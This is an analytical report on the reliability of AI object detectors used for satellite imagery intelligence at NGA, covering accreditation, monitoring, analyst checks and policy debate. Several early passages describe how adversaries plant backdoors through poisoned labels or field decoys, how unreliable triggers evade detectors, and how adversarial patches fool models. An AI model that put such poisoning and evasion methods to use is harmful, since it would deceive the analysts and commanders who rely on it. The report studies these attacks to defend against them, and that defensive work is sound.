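An attacker can also plant a backdoor that works only some of the time. In one test on language models, four detection programs that had been perfect on reliable backdoors did less well on unreliable ones, and the worst performed close to chance. That test included only 12 models, and in another test detection declined only slightly. An unreliable trigger is less useful against repeated surveillance. If it hides a bomber half the time, five independent passes have a 97 per cent chance of revealing the bomber at least once, assuming the detector would otherwise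 find it every time.

### Checking the data and repairing the model

The hashes that protect an image on its way from the satellite can also protect training data. In the aircraft example, comparing each training image with the archive's original would expose the 100 edited wings. A record of who drew each label would let the agency find and remove a dishonest labeller's other work. But a hash can't show whether a label was correct in the first place, so somebody still has to check the labels.

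A spot check may not reveal the tampering. A reviewer who checks 400 of the 20,000 images at random should expect to see two of the poisoned ones and has about a 13 per cent chance of seeing none. Two missing boxes would probably look like honest mistakes.

Having a second person label every image is a much stronger check, though it roughly doubles the labelling cost. Suppose two honest labellers would disagree on 1,000 images, and the saboteur raises that to about 1,100. The increase wouldn't look strange by itself, but anyone who settles the disputes by looking at the images will restore the missing boxes and may notice all the white squares. Double labelling fails if both labellers are dishonest, and it can't reveal a backdoor already in a pretrained model.

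Agencies can also keep a trusted holdout set of test images that their own analysts have labelled and no contractor has seen. Testing a model on these images should reveal general damage, and damage to one class if the set has enough examples of that class. It won't reveal a backdoor unless the images happen to contain the trigger.

Retraining on trusted data can weaken a backdoor. One TrojAI method, selective amnesia, first trains the model on randomly labelled images to erase both its proper task and the backdoor. It then retrains the model on the proper task with a small number of correct labels. Other methods correct the model's internal signals while it is running. In a test on street-sign models, one of these left the trigger working 7 per cent of the time and kept accuracy on clean images at 96 per cent or more. Pruning the model's weights left the trigger working 24 per cent of the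 time, and accuracy was only 51 per cent on models that had never had a backdoor.

Those reductions are useful, but Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, so defenders can't be certain that a repaired model is clean. If an agency has trustworthy data and enough time, training a model from scratch is probably safer.

### Retraining on images from the field

To keep its models current, NGA wants to retrain them on new images in hours if possible. But an adversary controls what many of those images show, so it can influence the training data without hacking into a computer.

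Suppose an air force parks dummy bombers with white squares on their wings at several bases. Analysts label them as dummies, and those labels go into the next round of training. The model may learn that a white square means a dummy. The air force then paints the same square on its real bombers so that the model will label them as dummies too. Every label in the training data was correct, so neither hashes nor a second labeller would have caught the problem.

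In GovCIO Media's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development*, Whitworth acknowledges that clever adversaries will "confound some of the training data". He trusts analysts with decades of experience to recognise this very quickly and recalibrate the model. They may well do so when the model starts making visible mistakes. But a backdoor has no visible effect until the adversary uses it, and the model then fails to detect something in an image that perhaps nobody opens.

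An agency could hold back new field data until someone has reviewed it, and run the old and new models side by side on the same images for a while. If the old model finds a bomber that the new one misses, an analyst should check the image. The comparison would catch the painted bombers only if they appeared before the agency retired the old model, and every week of delay leaves troops with a model that may not recognise the enemy's latest equipment.

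## How models are accredited and single reads are verified

An agency needs to test a model before anyone uses it and also check single reads before anyone acts on them, because even a well-tested model produces some wrong reads. It can't rely on checks alone, because there are far too many detections for people to investigate one by one. Whitworth said in 2025 that NGA gets millions a day.

### NGA's accreditation pilot

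In August 2024 Whitworth announced a pilot, Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM), to the Defense Writers Group. NGA (2024) repeated the announcement a few days later, saying that accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures".

So the examiners look at how a team built and tested its model. For a launcher detector, they would presumably ask where the training images came from, who labelled them, and whether the test images showed places absent from the training images. Read literally, the definition would allow a model with mediocre recall to pass if its developers had measured the recall properly. "Robustness" also refers to the procedures, not to the model's ability to withstand an adversarial patch.

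Accrediting a model can't show that its read of a particular image is correct. Suppose a model is right on 95 per cent of clear images and 40 per cent of hazy ones, and one test image in twenty is hazy. Its overall accuracy is 92 per cent, which an examiner might reasonably accept. But its read of a hazy image is more likely to be wrong than right.

In May 2025 Whitworth said that NGA had accredited two models, one used by NGA Maven and the other developed elsewhere in the intelligence community. NGA had also set criteria for a model card, a document that typically records a model's training data, intended uses, test results and known weaknesses. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* describes the card as standardised, which should make models easier to compare. Whitworth didn't give a pass mark, an accuracy figure for either model or the number of models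 that had failed. He had earlier declined to say how many models NGA runs, so it's unclear what share the two represent.

It is also unclear which models need accreditation. Whitworth wouldn't say whether NGA would require it of companies, but he expected it for any model that runs on a defence or GEOINT system and supports a call such as "confirmed" or "probable". DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* reports that the pilot covers generative AI as well as traditional computer vision. Whitworth's answer focused on visual models, which leaves some doubt about whether language models that write reads would need accreditation.

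By May 2026 NGA was inviting companies to a "computer vision model accreditation campaign", in which it validates their algorithms over 90 days, according to SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. The campaign is probably the successor to AGAIM, though the article doesn't mention AGAIM. Whitworth had promised a swift, repeatable process, unlike the slow security approval that government software normally needs.

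Companies with accredited models could have an advantage when they bid for contracts, which gives them a reason to take part but also to tune their models to the test. Luck also matters if NGA ranks the results. Suppose 50 companies submit models that all have a true accuracy of 80 per cent, and NGA tests each on a different set of 400 images. The best score will typically be between 84 and 85 per cent. Testing the leading models again on new images would remove most of that false advantage.

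It also matters who tests a model. Taylor reports that Maxar works with Enabled Intelligence to validate the models behind the detections it sells to NGA. Enabled Intelligence also holds NGA's large labelling contract, so its labellers' mistakes could end up in both the training data and the labels used to test the models.

A model retrained every week would go through about twelve versions in 90 days. NGA hasn't said publicly whether accreditation carries over to a retrained model. Pierson wants the original authorisation to cover retraining, updating and performance monitoring, because a fresh review of every version would leave troops with old software. Pierson's approach seems workable if each new version has to pass a fixed set of tests before release, with separate results for rare classes such as launchers.

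### Training the people

NGA also trains the people who build and use the models. It piloted its GEOINT Responsible AI Training (GREAT) in April and May 2024. Developers and users get different material, and everyone who takes the certification must sign a pledge to develop or use AI responsibly. According to NGA, the course teaches people to assess risk and covers the law of armed conflict and ways to limit collateral damage. In Via Satellite's *NGA Embraces AI to Help Manage Increase in Data*, Whitworth said the workforce needed accreditation and certification to work with AI.

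Neither the pledge nor the course description shows whether graduates catch more wrong reads than untrained colleagues. They may not, since Horowitz and Kahn found more automation bias among people who knew a little about AI than among those who knew least. NGA could test this by giving both groups the same set of images with a few planted errors.

### Testing against an opponent

Ordinary test images contain nothing designed to deceive the model. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme to develop defences against such deception and better ways of testing them. Its researchers built Armory, a common test platform on which a tester picks a model, a defence and an attack, then compares the scores with and without the attack. The test scenarios included adversarial patches on satellite images from the xView dataset.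 In 2024 DARPA handed tools from the programme to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office.

A fair test of a defence must let the attacker adapt to it. Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of vehicles normally but 30 per cent when they carry an adversarial patch. A new defence raises the second figure to 75 per cent. The tester then computes a new patch against the defended detector, which now finds 35 per cent of the patched vehicles. A developer who stopped testing at 75 per cent would have reported a protection that a capable enemy could remove.

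DARPA's later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to build a team that attacks military AI under realistic conditions. An enemy could combine a patch, a network intrusion and jamming, so the team is meant to combine such methods too. SABER focuses on autonomous ground and air vehicles, so its results may have little bearing on NGA's detectors. An agency could still copy the approach by having a team try to hide the agency's vehicles from its own satellites.

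### Monitoring after deployment

Once a model is in use, an agency can measure its false alarms by reviewing a random sample of its alarms. Reviewing 400 alarms at a minute each takes less than seven hours. If precision was 80 per cent in testing, the sample should contain about 320 real objects, and random variation would usually leave the number between 304 and 336. A month with only 280 is a clear sign that something has changed.

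Misses are much harder to measure. In the launcher search described earlier, the detector missed two launchers among roughly 99,000 cells that raised no alarm. If analysts examined 1,000 of those cells at random, they would have about a 2 per cent chance of including either launcher.

When an intercepted message or an informant reveals a launcher, an agency can check images of that place to see whether the detector marked it. This gradually builds a list of known misses, though launchers that other sources reveal may not be typical. The agency can also photograph its own launchers at known positions, which gives it plenty of examples, but not of the foreign equipment the detector is meant to find.

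### One launcher, checked step by step

At 09:10 on a Tuesday, a satellite photographs a clearing beside a forest road. A detector marks a long vehicle in the image as a mobile missile launcher, with a score of 0.87. In this example, the detection is one of the 1,018 alarms from the launcher search, of which 18 are real launchers. The times and success rates below are invented to show how evidence builds up and how long it takes to gather.

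A reviewer starts with the image's origin and date. If the satellite company signed the file, software can check the signature and capture time in seconds. This catches forged or altered images and old ones passed off as new. An unsigned image from social media might take an hour or more to check using shadows and satellite orbits. These checks do not detect decoys such as inflatable launchers, because an image of a decoy can be authentic and correctly dated.

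The reviewer next checks the model version and reads its card, which might include a warning that the model confuses pipe lorries with launchers and hasn't been tested on steeply slanted images. Reading the card takes a minute and doesn't settle whether the alarm is false, but it helps the reviewer know what to look for.

Comparing the score with the threshold is quick. Suppose the agency keeps every alarm above 0.5 for warning but sends only those above 0.8 for closer review. The reviewers then receive 15 real alarms and 300 false ones, so this alarm has about a 5 per cent chance of being real, despite its score of 0.87.

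An analyst then looks at the image, ideally before seeing the software's label, to reduce automation bias. Two minutes may be enough to notice pipes sticking out from under the canvas, or a sawmill at the end of the road. In *Partnering on AI Standards in GEOINT*, Bacastow, a geographer at Penn State, recounts how an expert who had two minutes with an aerial photograph used the vegetation, soil and bedrock to predict harmful bacteria on the ground, which no detector had a class for. But analysts also make mistakes, and here they dismiss three of the 15 launchers and accept 30 of the false alarms.

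Finding an earlier image and comparing it with the new one takes perhaps ten minutes. The comparison exposes sheds, wrecks and other objects that never move. If the earlier image shows an empty clearing, something has arrived since. This check can also mislead, because a real launcher that has stood in the same place for a month looks like a permanent object.

A radar image can rule out a painted outline or a trick of the light, but not the pipe lorry, which can fool both sensors. Getting a radar image may also take hours. If a launcher has a one-in-five chance of leaving each hour, the chance that it is still there after four hours is 41 per cent, so an empty clearing by then is weak evidence that the launcher was never there. The figures in the table assume that the radar satellite passed over almost immediately.

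The last source should be something other than imagery, such as radio traffic from a missile crew or a report that a missile unit has left its barracks. This evidence can expose a decoy that fooled both sensors, unless the enemy has also faked the radio traffic. Collecting it can take from minutes to days.

| After this check | Real alarms left | False alarms left | Share real | Time per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
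| Detector alone | 18 | 1,000 | 2% | – |
| Score above 0.8 | 15 | 300 | 5% | seconds |
| Analyst's look | 12 | 30 | 29% | 2 minutes |
| Earlier image | 11 | 12 | 48% | 10 minutes |
| Radar image | 10 | 4 | 71% | hours |
| Non-imagery source | 8 | 1 | 89% | minutes to days |

The origin and version checks aren't in the table because they would remove few alarms from a batch of genuine images that one model had processed.

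Doing the quick checks early reduces the number of radar images the agency needs from 1,018 to 23. The analysts spend ten and a half hours on 315 alarms and another seven comparing 42 of them with earlier images.

But the checks also rejected ten of the 20 launchers in the search area, and the detector had already missed two, leaving eight. An agency would do better to keep rejected alarms, with the reason for each rejection, than to delete them, because later evidence may show that some were real. An alarm that passes every check still has an 89 per cent chance of being real, well below the 99 per cent required in the earlier targeting example. For warning, a commander might want to be told much sooner, perhaps as soon as the analyst has looked at the alarm.

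Finally, somebody has to write down the judgement, which takes about five minutes. For this vehicle, if nobody has yet asked for non-imagery evidence, it could read:

"A vehicle in the clearing at 09:10 on Tuesday is likely a mobile missile launcher. It was absent last Thursday, and a radar image shows an object of the same length. The main alternative is a lorry carrying pipes, which this model version is known to confuse with launchers. We have not checked any non-imagery source."

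The last sentence matters because the probability depends on whether anybody has looked for other evidence. If nobody has, the probability is 71 per cent. If somebody has looked and found nothing, the vehicle belongs with the five alarms that failed the last check, two of which were real, so the probability is 40 per cent. A reader cannot tell which figure applies if the record mentions only the optical and radar images.

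### What the analytic standards require

Intelligence Community Directive 203 defines words such as "likely" and requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain what makes a judgement uncertain, and separate the underlying information from their assumptions. They must also consider alternative explanations and explain how a judgement has changed since earlier reports. They may not state their level of confidence in the evidence in the same sentence as the likelihood of the event.

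Software can meet some of these requirements quite easily, since a template can print the sensor, capture time, model version and the precision measured in testing. MeriTalk's *NGA Seeks AI-Powered Tech for Global GEOINT Change Detection* reports that in July 2026 NGA asked for some of this information in a related task. It sought software that automatically finds changes to the features on its maps and gives each result a location, date, source, area and confidence score. The article's list doesn't include the model version or an error rate, which a reader would need to interpret the score.

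A calibrated probability shows how uncertain a read is, but not why. Software could add "haze over the northern half of the image" if it measured haze, but it can't report a cause that nobody designed it to detect.

Providing alternative identifications is harder still. A detector can list its next-best class, such as a T-90 instead of a T-72, but it has no score for "inflatable copy" or "lorry carrying pipes" unless someone trained it on those. Developers could attach a list of the model's known confusions to every report, but the list wouldn't include new deceptions.

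It is also somewhat unclear whether the directive applies. It covers analytic products, and an agency could argue that a box on an image is only data. A sentence such as "two launchers have arrived since Thursday" looks much more like analysis, whether a person or a model wrote it. Pierson notes that analysts are personally responsible for judgements that may lead to military action. If no person has touched a product, an agency would have to name someone responsible for it, perhaps the official who approved the model for that use.

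### Other American rules

Directive 203 dates from 2015, and Pierson still cites it in her 2026 paper. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, is about weapons. Its 2023 version requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A detector that only supplies reads isn't a weapon, so the directive doesn't require anyone to check the detector's output, even if a planner later picks a target based on it.

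The Biden administration came closer to regulating reads themselves with a framework issued alongside its national security memorandum of October 2024. The framework barred agencies from circulating intelligence reports based solely on AI output unless readers could tell that they were. NGA's "machine-generated GEOINT" label would meet that requirement. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the memorandum and ordered a review of the policies made under that order. His order didn't name the memorandum, so whether the framework still binds agencies depends on the review's outcome.

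In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to form a team to write a common framework for assessing its AI models, due in 2027. Meanwhile, Pierson describes the Pentagon's own AI strategy of January 2026 as emphasising speed, operational integration and accountable leaders.

### Should machines look first?

In Pierson's view, "Recommendations that begin with governance begin in the wrong place." She wants software to make the first pass over every image by default, with scanning by hand an exception that somebody has to justify. She thinks slow adoption is the greater danger, because China is building systems that detect changes and alert commanders quickly while Americans wait for people to review images in sequence.

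Her strongest point is that for images nobody opens, any detector that finds something is an improvement, as long as its false alarms don't overwhelm the analysts. She is also right that agencies hold software to a higher standard than people. They expect software to be accurate, explainable and hard to deceive, but few analysts have had their recall measured on hazy images, so the fair response is to test the analysts too.

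The case for having software screen images first is less clear for places that analysts already watch closely. Suppose analysts examine every image of a missile base, and one image in a hundred shows a launcher. If they miss launchers as often as the volunteers in the luggage experiment missed rare tools, they find 70 per cent. If software screens the images first and half of those it passes on show a launcher, the analysts find 93 per cent of the launchers in those images, because people miss far less when targets are common. The overall share found is the software's recall multiplied by 0.93, so screening first finds more launchers only if recall is above about 75 per cent. At 60 per cent, the figure reported from Maven's early tests, the agency would find 56 per cent of the launchers, compared with 70 per cent without the software.

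MeriTalk quotes Rear Admiral Baker as saying that an image has already been through computer vision when an NGA analyst sees it, while Pierson writes that analysts still scan by hand. Both can be true if the software checks every image and analysts still open all the important ones. A miss by the software then does little harm, but it becomes dangerous if analysts stop opening the images the software left unmarked.

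Pierson's evidence is mostly about speed. The best-known example comes from Whitworth, who said that a 20-person team at Fort Bragg, using NGA Maven and the Maven Smart System, matched or beat the efficiency of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 people. He didn't say how many of either team's targets were correct. Pierson's historical parallel also leaves out reliability. She argues that France lost to Germany in 1940 despite having more tanks, and in many respects better ones, because Germany had organised itself around a new way of fighting. The comparison supports her case only if the detectors work as reliably as the tanks and radios did.

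She also wants agencies to learn by using the software in real operations instead of relying on abstract performance metrics. Field use exposes false alarms, because an analyst who opens the image can see that the supposed launcher is a shed, but misses go unnoticed unless another source reveals them. A system can therefore appear to improve in the field while it still misses the same launchers.

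Bacastow argues for stronger standards. He warns that biased models and altered data can have serious consequences, particularly as the public can't see most of this work. He argues that testers should measure whether AI helps a mission succeed, not only whether parts of a system meet technical standards. General standards can miss what matters in GEOINT, such as whether a model uses the correct border between two countries. He doesn't call for a halt, and he accepts that standards have costs.

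He finds it difficult to decide what to measure against, because intelligence often lacks a settled truth. His example is the fall of the Berlin Wall, which experts failed to predict. An agency that waited for agreement on what counts as success might wait for ever. But whether a launcher stood in a clearing on Tuesday has a definite answer, and an agency can often establish it by using its own vehicles. His objection therefore shouldn't delay tests of ordinary detectors, though it does apply to software that claims to predict what an enemy will do.

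More checking isn't necessarily safer. Images remain unopened while an agency runs tests, and a warning that arrives after the launcher has left is worth little more than no warning. At Minab, several reviewers approved the target and none caught the error.

Pierson and Bacastow disagree less than her language suggests. She accepts that models for targeting need validation across sensors, conditions and time, and she wants common benchmarks, tests with negative examples, and doctrine on how machine errors carry through into reports. They mainly disagree about whether that work should delay fielding. It probably shouldn't when a model cues analysts to images they would otherwise ignore, but the arithmetic above gives little support for fielding a model before the work is done if its reads could lead directly to a strike.

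NGA seems to be moving in her direction. In Via Satellite's *Enabled by AI, NGA Director Focused on Mission, Transformation, and Workforce* (2026), Bredenkamp said the agency's new Rapid Capabilities Office would take more risk to adopt new technology faster. Bredenkamp's deputy, Brett Markham, has been more cautious about what the technology can deliver. In the speech that SpaceNews reported, he said some people think NGA already knows everything all the time, adding, "I wish that were true."

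A trial could settle much of the argument. NGA could randomly assign half of its monitored sites to machine-first review and the rest to manual review for a month. A separate team would then review all the images slowly and count what each method missed. The slow review would be expensive, but a few dozen busy sites might be enough. Markham (2026) told Congress in *National Security Space Programs* that NGA analysts had tested AI tools in simulated crises during Keen Edge, an exercise with Japan and Australia, but he gave no results. Pierson doesn't cite any trial that compares the two methods.
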